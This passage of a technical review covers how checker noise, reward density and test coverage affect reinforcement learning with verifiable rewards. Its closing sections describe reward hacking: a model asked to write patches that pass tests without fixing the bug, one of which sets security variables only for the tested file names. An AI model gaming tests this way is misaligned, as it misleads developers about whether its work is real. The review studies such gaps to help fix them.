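They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipping the test suites' verdicts. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 updates per run with eight rollouts per problem. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

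| False positives | False negatives | $J$ | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row. The collapse in the last row is surprisingly complete for a checker only slightly worse than a coin toss. Rad and colleagues suspect that the failing policy wrote longer and longer answers. Answers that exceed the length limit score zero even if they would have reached a correct solution, which would have lowered $J$ further.

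The evidence that noisy training reaches the same endpoint is weaker. All the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues take no position on what would have happened later. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether extra computing power closes the gap. It trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with varying numbers of rollouts per question. The accuracy gap persisted even with many more rollouts. This warns developers that extra rollouts may not offset noise, but it doesn't quite refute the theory. Extra rollouts average out the chance part of each update but leave the expected signal at $J$ times its normal size, and making up for that takes more updates.

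### Why false positives usually cost more

Two rows of the table have the same $J$ of 0.3, but the policy did better with false negatives alone (16.0%) than with false positives alone (14.6%). The explanation lies in $\tilde\sigma$. From the algebra of El Mansouri and colleagues,

$$\tilde\sigma^2 = J^2 s(1-s) + s\,b(1-b) + (1-s)\,a(1-a)$$

The middle term is the variation that false negatives add, weighted by the share of correct attempts. The last term is the variation that false positives add, weighted by the share of wrong attempts. When success is rare, almost every attempt could produce a false positive. If the policy solved every problem 12.8% of the time, $\tilde\sigma$ would be 0.19 with false negatives alone and 0.44 with false positives alone. Since the signal is proportional to $J/\tilde\sigma$, it would be about 2.3 times as strong with false negatives alone.

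On a hard bug, most groups of eight patches contain no correct one, so a perfect checker gives them all zeros and the policy learns nothing from them. If the checker wrongly rejects the only correct patch in a group, the policy just misses a chance to learn. But if the checker wrongly accepts one patch in a group where all eight are wrong, that patch gets an advantage of +2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight. With a 5% false-positive rate, 34% of all-wrong groups contain at least one such error. These errors cancel out in the long run, but until then they push the policy in random directions.

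Some training methods amplify the effect of false positives. Budianu and Bejar point out in *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown* that the MaxRL algorithm weights each success by $(N-K)/K$, where $K$ of $N$ attempts pass. If only one of eight attempts passes, it gets a weight of 7, even if it is a false positive.

Which type of error does more harm depends on the success rate. If the policy solved 87.2% of its problems instead of 12.8%, the two values of $\tilde\sigma$ would swap and false negatives would do more harm. The equation also implies that late in training the share of wrong answers shrinks as $1/t^2$ if there are no false negatives, but only as $1/t$ if there are some. Rad and colleagues cite this difference in support of their experimental result, but it supports the opposite conclusion, because it favours the checker that makes only false positives. Their policy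 still failed about four-fifths of the validation problems when training ended, so the experiment probably never reached that late phase. The claim that false positives do more harm is therefore best read as applying to hard tasks, and the direct evidence for it is a gap of 1.4 points.

### How much noise real runs tolerate

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for a share of the questions, so that right answers to those questions scored as wrong and wrong answers as right. Gupta and Joshi report that with 40% of questions reversed, which makes $J$ just 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. At 50%, where $J$ is zero, it did not learn.

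Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta of about the same size, collapsed when only 30% of questions were reversed. At that rate $J$ is 0.4, and the equation predicts slow progress at worst. But the equation describes the average update. Real training takes a limited number of steps of finite size, and a run of bad ones may do damage that later steps can't repair.

How the errors are distributed within a group also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems with three tests each. Each group had 16 rollouts, and each rollout's reward was the share of tests it passed. In the main experiment, they inverted all the test results in a group at once, with a set probability. The table shows the average score over two late evaluations, with three to six runs per setting.

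| Groups inverted | Late score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0.355 |

At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 points worse than clean training to 1.8 points better, so the true loss could be larger than the averages suggest. The validation set also has only 90 problems.

Inverting individual rollouts did more harm than inverting whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the best score during training averaged 0.864 over two runs with individual inversions, compared with 0.891 with group inversions and 0.900 with no noise. The way GRPO computes advantages suggests why. Inverting a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage but preserves its size, so at a rate of 10% the average advantage is exactly 80% of the clean one. If all 16 attempts in a group are right, inverting the group changes every reward from 1 to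 0, and the group still gives no learning signal. With individual errors, there is an 81% chance that at least one of the 16 right attempts scores as a failure, and the update then pushes the policy away from a good answer. Groups with all attempts right become common once the policy is doing well.

Plesner and colleagues also tried 25 combinations of false-positive and false-negative rates, but their design could not show which error is worse. They decided once per group whether to apply each kind of error. Applying only false negatives turns every score in the group into 0, and applying only false positives turns every score into 1. Either way, the scores are all equal and there is nothing to compare, so swapping the two rates has essentially no effect.

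El Mansouri and colleagues flipped the score of each answer separately, and most of their accuracy losses were larger. They trained for ten passes through the data with five rollouts per question, using a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. The table gives final accuracy in percent. The middle noise level has 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, and the heavier one has 30% false positives and 40% false negatives.

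| Model and task | $J = 1$ | $J = 0.7$ | $J = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.33 | 69.40 | 62.21 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.69 | 59.84 | 50.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.93 | 39.70 | 34.24 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.76 | 51.01 | 52.56 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.24 | 39.49 | 24.87 |

The same noise lowered one model's score by 0.2 points and another's by 27.4. Some of that spread may be luck, because the experiments used one fixed random seed, but $J$ is clearly a poor guide to how many points a particular model will lose. The results also don't support a simple division between robust Qwen models and fragile Llama models.

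One possible cause of a permanent loss is the KL penalty, the term that keeps the policy close to its reference copy. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with this penalty, noise lowers the accuracy at which training settles. The effect is easiest to see in the variant without the standard deviation. If $s_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference copy's success rate and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the best compromise between reward and penalty is a success rate $s^*$ with

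$$\log\frac{s^*}{1-s^*} = \log\frac{s_{\text{ref}}}{1-s_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{J}{\beta}$$

With a very strong penalty, $\beta = 1$, a policy that starts at 50% would settle at 73% with a perfect checker and at 62% with a $J$ of 0.5, no matter how long it trained. But the experiments used a $\beta$ of 0.01. Even at the heaviest noise tested, where $J$ is 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of success by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which puts the endpoint close to 100%. The penalty therefore probably explains little of the loss in the table. The limited budget and the absence of clipping, which normally keeps each update within a narrow band, are more likely causes. In a short test with Llama-3.2-1B, restoring standard clipping raised accuracy under noise by about six points.

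Wrong answer keys affect learning differently from random flips. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used the model's own wrong answers as incorrect labels. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A model rewarded only for using the right format did better than one trained entirely on wrong labels. On a mislabelled question, the checker accepts the same wrong answer every time and rejects the right one, so $J$ for that question is negative. An imperfect checker can therefore be good enough when its errors are random but destructive when they repeat, which largely reconciles the titles of the two papers.

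### Correct answers that matchers reject

Answer matchers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, and they can do so often. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, which found that 38.5% were correct and had most often been rejected because their language, formatting or notation differed from the key. In another study in their survey, rule-based matchers accepted 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics on average, but only 35% to 58% in general science.

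Much of this comes from how developers set up the matcher. One audit ran four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers on rewrites that were provably equal to the reference answer. The strictest accepted 53.8% of the rewrites and the most lenient 95.2%. For one configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on input it should have handled.

These errors depend on how the policy writes its answer, so they are not strictly random. This can help the developer, because a policy that gets no reward for unboxed answers soon learns to box them, which lowers the false-negative rate. But the policy can't easily avoid rejections caused by the question itself, such as when the reference answer has many equivalent forms. In one set of groups of eight rollouts, the matcher's failures were substantially correlated, so if it failed once on a question, it tended to fail on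 that question again.

### Correcting the gradient

A developer who knows both error rates can undo the bias on paper. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose a backward correction, which replaces each reward $r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - a}{J}$$

With 5% false positives and 10% false negatives, a pass becomes 1.12 and a failure −0.06. Right attempts then average 0.9 × 1.12 − 0.1 × 0.06 ≈ 1, and wrong ones average 0.05 × 1.12 − 0.95 × 0.06 ≈ 0, which are the intended values. But dividing by $J$ also magnifies the random part of the reward. When $J$ is 0.1, a single wrong score counts ten times as much as it would without the correction.

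Ordinary GRPO would cancel this correction, just as it computes the same advantages from rewards of 1 and −1 as from rewards of 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues therefore apply their corrections after computing the advantages. El Mansouri and colleagues instead divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that a perfect checker would have given.

Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction that needs only the false-negative rate, $b$. One rate can be enough if each pass gets a weight of $b$ and each failure a weight of $b - 1$. Right attempts then average $(1-b)b + b(b-1) = 0$ and wrong ones average $-J$, so the update still favours right attempts without the developer having to know $a$. To estimate $b$ during training, they have a small language model recheck about 10% of the matcher's rejections. When the matcher's false negatives depended on formatting, the correction raised accuracy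 from 20.4% to 31.2%. With the errors of real checkers, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

El Mansouri and colleagues report gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics with existing reward models. To estimate the error rates, they set aside 20% of the training examples and changed numbers in half of the correct answers to make them wrong. These artificial mistakes may well be easier or harder for a reward model to detect than the policy's own mistakes.

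It is also unclear why their correction works. In the variant without the standard deviation, correcting the reward only multiplies every advantage by $1/J$. The optimizer they used largely cancels changes in the overall size of the gradient, so the main remaining effect should be a weaker KL penalty relative to the reward. They kept the penalty at 0.01 in their comparisons, which therefore don't show whether simply lowering it would work as well. On GSM8K with 20% false positives and 30% false negatives, correction took Llama-3.2-1B from 52.99% to 68.51%, above the 65.69% it reached with perfect rewards. Merely undoing the noise should not beat noiseless training. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization, a restraint that helps a model do better on new problems.

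A correction doesn't help if the errors don't fit its assumptions. Gupta and Joshi note that the forward correction failed on wrong labels drawn from the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates.

### Gains from random rewards

A model can improve when trained on a reward that ignores the answer, even though such a reward has a $J$ of zero and should teach nothing. When Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, according to Gupta and Joshi, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama models and OLMo2 gained little or got worse, and the Qwen gains mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found a similar split with wrong labels. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost every label was wrong, while Llama models earned high rewards in training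 but did worse on new problems.

Shao and colleagues attribute the accuracy gain from random rewards to clipping. Random rewards are equally likely to push a token's probability up or down, but Plesner and colleagues show that the clipped objective keeps these pushes from fully cancelling. Once a token's probability has moved outside the permitted band, pushes back toward the band still count and pushes further away don't. A token with a probability of 0.05 reaches the upper edge of a 20% band at 0.06, while one with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the edge, because probabilities stop at 1. Clipping therefore restrains increases in rare choices more than in common ones, and over many updates the policy's existing tendencies can grow stronger. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, tends to reason in the style of computer code. If its answers are more often right when it does so, strengthening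 that tendency raises accuracy without any information from the reward.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The paper then trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have seen. Correct rewards raised its performance above the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random or inverted rewards produced either no improvement or small, unstable gains, which the paper attributes to learning the answer format.

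Others think the model's strength at the task determines whether random rewards help. Chen and colleagues, also covered in Gupta and Joshi's survey, calculate that clipping bias is too small to provide a useful signal, and they find that random rewards can improve models outside the Qwen family. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) compared a Qwen and a Llama model on several kinds of task. With random rewards, both improved on some logic tasks that suited them, but neither improved on harder ones. In mathematics, only the Qwen model held up. The paper concludes that the fit between model and task matters more than contamination alone.

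These explanations are partly compatible. Contamination and prior skill describe what the model had already learned, and clipping describes how an uninformative reward could bring it out. Memorized answers can't explain the gains by themselves, because something in the training still has to make the model recall them more often. Clipping can help only if the model already has a useful habit to strengthen. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules, and nobody has yet separated these factors in a single experiment.

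The dispute affects how to interpret the tolerance results, since a model that improves with random rewards will also appear to tolerate noise. Lv and colleagues and Rad and colleagues partly address this worry with runs at a $J$ of zero. Qwen2.5-7B failed to learn in one study and Qwen2.5-3B gained 0.6 points in the other, so the much larger gains at positive $J$ must have come mostly from the reward. The 50% setting of Plesner and colleagues is a less clean control because they left a penalty for missing code blocks uncorrupted. With that signal alone, the best scores during training averaged 0.599, up from 0.487 for the untrained model.

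## Reward density: how much each check teaches

A checker can be cheap, fast and free of errors and still give the policy very little to learn from. When a harness runs 52 tests on a patch for the Django bug and returns a 1 or a 0, the training algorithm receives only that digit for an attempt that may have taken dozens of commands and tens of thousands of tokens.

### At most one bit per attempt

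Information theory measures how much an outcome teaches by how uncertain it was beforehand. The unit is the bit, the information in one toss of a fair coin. If an attempt passes with probability $p$, the average information in one pass/fail check is the entropy

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass/fail check gives the most information, an average of 1 bit per attempt, when the policy succeeds 50% of the time. At a 1% success rate, a pass gives 6.6 bits but happens only once in 100 attempts, and each failure gives about 0.014 bits because it was almost certain. The average is 0.081 bits per attempt, and it drops to 0.011 at a 0.1% success rate. Swapping the pass and failure rates doesn't change the average, so a task that the policy solves 99% of the time also yields 0.081 bits per attempt.

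The essay *bits per sample* compares this with supervised learning, where the model sees the right answer and learns $-\log_2 p$ bits from it. For an answer the model would have given once in 1,000 tries, that is about 10 bits instead of 0.011. Pretraining works this way on every token. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that most of pretraining yields about 3 bits per token, so 10,000 tokens of text supply about 30,000 bits, while a rollout of the same length supplies at most one.

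By this measure, a model absorbs little information even over a whole training run. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* calculates that the 5.3 million rollouts behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero correspond to 5.3 million bits, or about 670 kilobytes. The lab also tested LoRA, a technique that freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on instead. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, the smallest, 3-million-parameter add-on for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did as well as training all the weights. When the lab trained on worked examples, small add-ons fell behind once they ran out of capacity. These results fit the estimate, but they don't measure how many bits the model absorbed.

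A few bits of reward can still improve a model a lot. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, notes that reinforcement learning often brings strong gains within ten updates, which pretraining almost never does. Its explanation is that most of pretraining's bits concern the exact wording of a text, while the reward's single bit concerns whether the task succeeded. As evidence that the amount of information isn't what matters most, the essay says that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though it makes every token a target. The essay also says that so few bits can move a model only a short way from its pretrained state, and that learning stalls if almost no attempt succeeds. The number of bits therefore poorly predicts how much a run will improve a capable model,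 but it is more useful for identifying tasks the model can't learn from at all.

### Groups that teach nothing

Low entropy shows up in GRPO as groups in which every rollout gets the same reward. If attempts are independent, all eight in a group pass with probability $p^8$ and all eight fail with probability $(1-p)^8$. The chance that the group has mixed results, and so changes the policy, is

$$P = 1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

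| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Groups of eight with mixed results | Rollouts per mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 99% | 8 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 34% | 24 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 7.7% | 104 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 0.8% | 1,004 |

Larger groups help. At a success rate of 5%, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, calculate that going from 8 rollouts to 32 raises the share of mixed groups from 34% to 81%. They also give a rule for choosing the group size $n$. To get mixed results with probability $\tau$ on a hard task, a developer needs roughly

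$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1-\tau)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For an 80% chance this comes to about 160 rollouts at a success rate of 1%, and about 1,600 at 0.1%.

When a hard task does produce a signal, it usually comes from a single success. In a group of eight, that success has an advantage of +2.65, equal in size to the total for the seven failures (−0.38 each). It has an even greater effect on the direction of the update. If the eight gradients were equally long and pointed in unrelated directions, the success would account for 7/8 of the update's squared length, because the failures' gradients would not add up in any one direction. If the one patch that fixes the Django bug also deletes a useful comment, the update reinforces the deletion as strongly as the fix, and the group has no second success that keeps the comment. Pu and colleagues think this mixture of long stretches without a signal and sudden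 spikes is plausibly why earlier researchers found hard tasks harmful and dropped them.

### Why long tasks make it worse

A long task offers more chances to fail. If each step of a repair works 99% of the time and one failed step ruins the result, a 100-step repair succeeds 37% of the time and a 500-step repair only 0.7%.

Models can complete longer tasks than before, and the length is growing quickly. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled human would need for it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer,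 harder tasks with checkable answers. The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, but that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, so a pass/fail check on a task of that length still yields a full bit. But that bit is now the only feedback on work that would take a person 27 hours instead of one. Since all the tokens in an attempt share one advantage, the algorithm has to find the decisive choices by comparing many attempts. Longer attempts also take longer to generate, so there is time for fewer of them.

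### Choosing where to spend rollouts

The simplest remedy is to discard groups whose results are all the same and keep sampling until the batch is full. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, uses this method, called dynamic sampling. Every update is then full of useful groups, but generating the discarded ones still takes compute. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (Nomand, Voss and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 54.0% on five mathematics benchmarks with dynamic sampling, compared with 46.5% with ordinary sampling. Dynamic sampling used 630,000 rollouts, while ordinary sampling used 150,000.

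*DUET* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested DAPO with a cap on rollouts and found little difference in accuracy from GRPO. On MATH-500, a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 57.6% with DAPO and 56.8% with GRPO, and one with 4 billion scored 73.2% with DAPO and 74.5% with GRPO. DAPO was also slower in both cases. The two studies used different models and settings, but together they suggest that much of DAPO's benefit comes from the extra rollouts.

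SARA, the method that Nomand and colleagues propose, stops sampling a task once mixed results look unlikely. It starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally probable. After $n$ failures in a row, the chance that a group of $k$ will end up mixed is then

$$\frac{k-n}{k+1}$$

For a group of eight, this is 89% before the first attempt, 44% after four failures and 22% after six. SARA abandons the task when this figure falls below a chosen threshold, and uses the remaining rollouts on a new one. A run of successes triggers the same rule, since a task the policy always solves is equally useless.

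| Method | Average accuracy | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 46.5% | 150,000 |
| Predicting difficulty from past results | 53.1% | 150,000 |
| Dynamic sampling | 54.0% | 630,000 |
| SARA | 53.3% | 490,000 |
| SARA with predicted difficulty | 54.9% | 210,000 |

SARA used 22% fewer rollouts than dynamic sampling, with slightly lower accuracy. That saving looks less impressive because a method that picks tasks by their past results (second row) did almost as well with less than a third of SARA's rollouts. Stopping early seems most useful for correcting wrong predictions, and combining the two methods gave the best average in the table. However, the margins are about a point, and the models were small and trained on a single GPU.

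Hu and colleagues instead vary the number of rollouts per task. Their method, DUET, estimates how much the updates from a task's recent attempts differed from one another. It then gives the task rollouts in proportion to that spread divided by the square root of the attempts' average length. Each task starts with 4 rollouts and can later receive from 1 to 32. DUET also cuts off most attempts that run unusually long without producing an answer. With half the rollout budget, it beat full-budget GRPO on MATH-500 by 5.3 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 2.2 points for the 4-billion-parameter one, in less than half the time. But on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the half-budget version scored 2.9 points below GRPO on GSM8K.

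All these methods push training toward tasks of middling difficulty, and a developer can also select such tasks directly. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments, including one that found training most effective on tasks the model solved about half the time and another that kept only tasks with success rates between 20% and 80%. Even at the ends of that range, 83% of groups of eight attempts include both successes and failures. Self-play in games has a similar effect automatically, because a player wins about half its games against an equal opponent.

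Difficulty also depends on how much the model may write. Wachi and colleagues divide the token limit by the average number of tokens the model needs to reach its first correct solution. Ratios of 1.5 to 2.0 worked best in their experiments. If a solution were equally likely to appear at every token, these ratios would give success rates of 78% to 86%, well above the 50% at which entropy peaks. One likely reason is that the reward in their theory is higher for earlier solutions, so rewards can differ even when every attempt in a group succeeds.

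A selection made at the start soon goes out of date because tasks get easier as the policy improves. Removing the hardest tasks can also remove ones that will be useful later. In experiments by Pu and colleagues with 32 rollouts per task, the hardest tier kept producing mixed groups long after the easy tiers had stopped, and dropping it lowered performance by 6.0 points.

### Partial credit

A finer score can separate attempts that would otherwise all fail. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria and a response meets each one 80% of the time, independently of the others. The response passes with probability $0.8^{10} \approx 11\%$ under all-or-nothing scoring, while its expected score under averaged scoring is 0.8. The pass/fail result carries 0.49 bits of information on average, and the averaged score carries about 2.3. In a group of eight such responses, all-or-nothing scoring gives at least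 one pass and one fail 60% of the time, whereas averaged scores almost always differ.

The gap is wider for a weaker model. If it meets each criterion half the time, it passes all ten once in 1,024 attempts, and fewer than one group in 100 has mixed results. (Real criteria tend to be correlated, which makes complete passes more common than this.)

Averaging also changes what the policy learns to do. A typical SWE-bench task has 51 tests that already pass before the fix and one that doesn't. An empty patch would score 51/52, or 98%. A patch that fixes the bug but breaks two other tests would score 96%, so GRPO would reward doing nothing more than a nearly correct repair. A developer can avoid this by giving the failing test more weight, but any partial credit rewards some incomplete work.

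*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) analyses the trade-off between bias and variance for judging models. It defines the bias from partial credit as the averaged score minus the strict one, so a response that meets nine of ten criteria scores 0.9 instead of 0, a bias of 0.9. Averaging $K$ independent judgments reduces the variance from the judge's errors to at most $1/(4K)$. An averaged checklist gives a better update than a single verdict when this reduction outweighs the bias. Correlated errors shrink the benefit, and a longer checklist can't make up for a judge that consistently approves incomplete work.

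Separate judgments can also be more accurate. Dash and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B judge responses to prompts with requirements that a program can check exactly, such as a length limit or a forbidden word. Its $J$ was 0.26 when it judged whole responses and 0.57 when it judged one requirement at a time. Nearly all of the difference came from recognizing success, since the judge accepted 55% of fully correct responses but 86% of correctly met requirements, while its false-positive rate stayed at about 29%.

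Dash and colleagues then trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from the company Cohere, on averaged checklist scores. Its score on IFEval, a test of following such instructions, rose from 73.9% to 84.2% with a 20-billion-parameter judge and to 85.0% with the 120-billion one. With the exact program, it rose to 88.9%. These gains are relative to the model before this training, so they include any improvement that a pass/fail reward would also have produced. For a variant in which the model judges its own answers, they use a compromise that gives 1 for a complete pass and a scaled-down average for anything less. With a scale of 0.5, an answer that meets nine of ten criteria gets 0.45, which leaves a strong incentive to meet the tenth.

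### Credit for steps and written feedback

An averaged score still doesn't show which part of a long attempt mattered. Rewards for individual steps can show this, and Lean can supply them for the tactics in a proof. In other domains, developers have often trained a process reward model to score the steps, which requires additional training and introduces another set of errors for the policy to exploit.

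*VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gets step-level credit from the final checker itself. For a flight booking, for example, the checker might test whether the booking went through, the price was within budget and the route was right. VICT looks for the action that made each condition true or false and adjusts that action's advantage by a limited amount. The final reward stays the same, and VICT makes no adjustment if the link between an action and a condition is unclear.

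Li and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

| Method | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 65.0% |
| SALT | 85.2% | 74.7% |
| VICT | 91.0% | 81.7% |

GiGPO compares actions that different rollouts took from the same situation, and SALT combines rollouts into a graph to find where they diverged. Neither uses the checker's internal conditions, yet GiGPO achieved about three-quarters of VICT's gain on ALFWorld. Most of the improvement there seems to come from having any step-level credit, although VICT's advantage over GiGPO was larger on WebShop. It would be harder to assign credit to individual steps in bug repair, because a test often passes only after several edits, with no single one responsible.

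A failing test usually produces an error message as well as a verdict. For the Django patch, the message might report that the function raised no error when it received an empty list. At 3 bits per token, a 40-token message would hold about 120 bits. Many of those bits would be irrelevant, but the message points to the fault, which a reward of 0 cannot do. Standard GRPO doesn't learn from the message directly. Pu and colleagues, for example, mask the environment's output so that only tokens the model wrote contribute to the update.

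A developer can instead put the feedback in the prompt for another attempt. At the success rates in Rozanov and colleagues' GPU-kernel experiment, a pass/fail check would carry 0.91 bits of information with expert advice and 0.74 without. Written feedback might therefore make the ordinary reward more informative too. But a policy that learns to succeed with advice may not succeed without it.

### When a final pass or fail is enough

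Pu and colleagues dispute that long tasks need denser rewards. They trained Qwen3-14B on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated everyday apps and a hidden test suite checks only the final state. Each update used 32 rollouts of each of the 90 training tasks, or 2,880 in total, with up to 50 turns per rollout. The reward was 1 if every test passed and 0 otherwise. After 90 updates, the success rate on new tasks had risen from 22.8% to 79.5%. When allowed twice as many turns at test time, the trained model reached 83.2% on those tasks and 66.1% on a harder set that included apps it had never seen.

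Pu and colleagues then repeated the training, changing one setting at a time. Giving credit for the share of tests passed lowered the result by 1.8 points. Cutting the group from 32 rollouts to eight lowered it by 16.4 points, which they take as support for their view that others needed partial credit because they explored too little. But the smaller groups also meant a quarter as many rollouts over the whole run, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of group size from the effect of the amount of experience. Each variant had only one run, and a difference of 1.8 points could easily be chance. The result is better evidence that partial credit was unnecessary here than that it did harm.

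The model's initial success rate also matters. A model that already solves 22.8% of similar tasks gets both passes and failures in most groups of eight attempts, and groups in which every attempt failed disappeared within about ten updates. The experiment shows that a pass/fail reward can work over dozens of turns when the model sometimes succeeds, but not that larger groups would make a task with a success rate of one in 100,000 trainable. Fifty turns in simulated apps is also probably very different from 27 hours of skilled work.

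Pu and colleagues also applied their approach to bug repair, with 16 rollouts per task. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 31.3% to 47.9% on SWE-bench Verified. The reward here had a third level, −0.2 for an attempt that crashed, ran out of time or left no patch that the harness could apply. This small penalty can have a large effect because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. If all 16 attempts fail and half of them leave no usable patch, those eight get an advantage of −1 and the eight wrong patches get +1. The model therefore learns to submit a usable patch from a group that would have given no training signal under pass/fail scoring.

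## Coverage: whether the checker tests the intended goal

Even a very detailed score rewards only what the checker tests. If coverage is low, the checker can apply its criterion perfectly and still reward the wrong thing, because the criterion leaves out part of the intended goal.

### Two kinds of fault

The criterion for the Django bug is that a patch must pass 52 particular tests. The goal is that the function should raise an error for every argument of the wrong type, without breaking anything else. If a good patch fails because a server crashes, the checker has applied the criterion incorrectly. But the patch with the truthiness mistake does pass all 52 tests, and would do so on every run. The fault there is in the criterion, because none of the tests covers empty lists. Gupta and Joshi call the first kind of fault verifier error and the second specification error, and point out that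 a better judge fixes only verifier error.

A short calculation shows how little a better checker may help. Let $g$ be the share of wrong attempts that nevertheless meet the criterion. Suppose the checker accepts a share $\alpha$ of the attempts that don't meet the criterion and rejects a share $\beta$ of those that do. Measured against the goal, the false-positive rate is

$$a = g(1-\beta) + (1-g)\,\alpha$$

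With $g$ at 20% and both error rates at 5%, $a$ is 0.19 + 0.04 = 0.23, or 23%. If the checker never misjudged its criterion, $a$ would still be 20%. To bring $a$ below $g$, the developer has to change the criterion, for instance by adding a test with an empty list.

A criterion can also demand too much, like the test in the Django example that rejects a correct fix because one word of its error message differs. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* found both problems in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 coding tasks. Some tests enforced implementation details that the instructions never mentioned, and others let incomplete fixes pass. The paper estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Even careful reviewers can disagree about what a task requires. Human engineers picked low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, but a review by AI agents with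 a final human judgment did so in only 4.1%.

### Gaps in test suites

Researchers found large gaps in test suites before RLVR became common. In 2023, one group increased the number of tests 80-fold for HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. Gupta and Joshi report that measured success rates fell by up to 28.9%.

Test suites for larger programs have similar gaps. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for half of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Its method writes tests for code that the existing tests don't reach, then writes plausible but incorrect patches and adds tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it fell to fifth place.

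Those agents were trying to fix the bugs, but Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a model to write patches that pass the tests without solving the issue. The model received the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the developers' fix. One of its patches for Django set the required security variables only for the exact file names in the test.

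The first version of Rajan's paper reported such patches for 14 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, which is the source of the often-repeated 28.5% figure. The November 2026 version corrects this to 11 tasks, or 22.4%, because the patches reported as wrong for the other three were the developers' own fix or trivial rewrites of it. Rajan found the error by comparing every passing patch with the developers' fix, first as text and then by running both on the same inputs.

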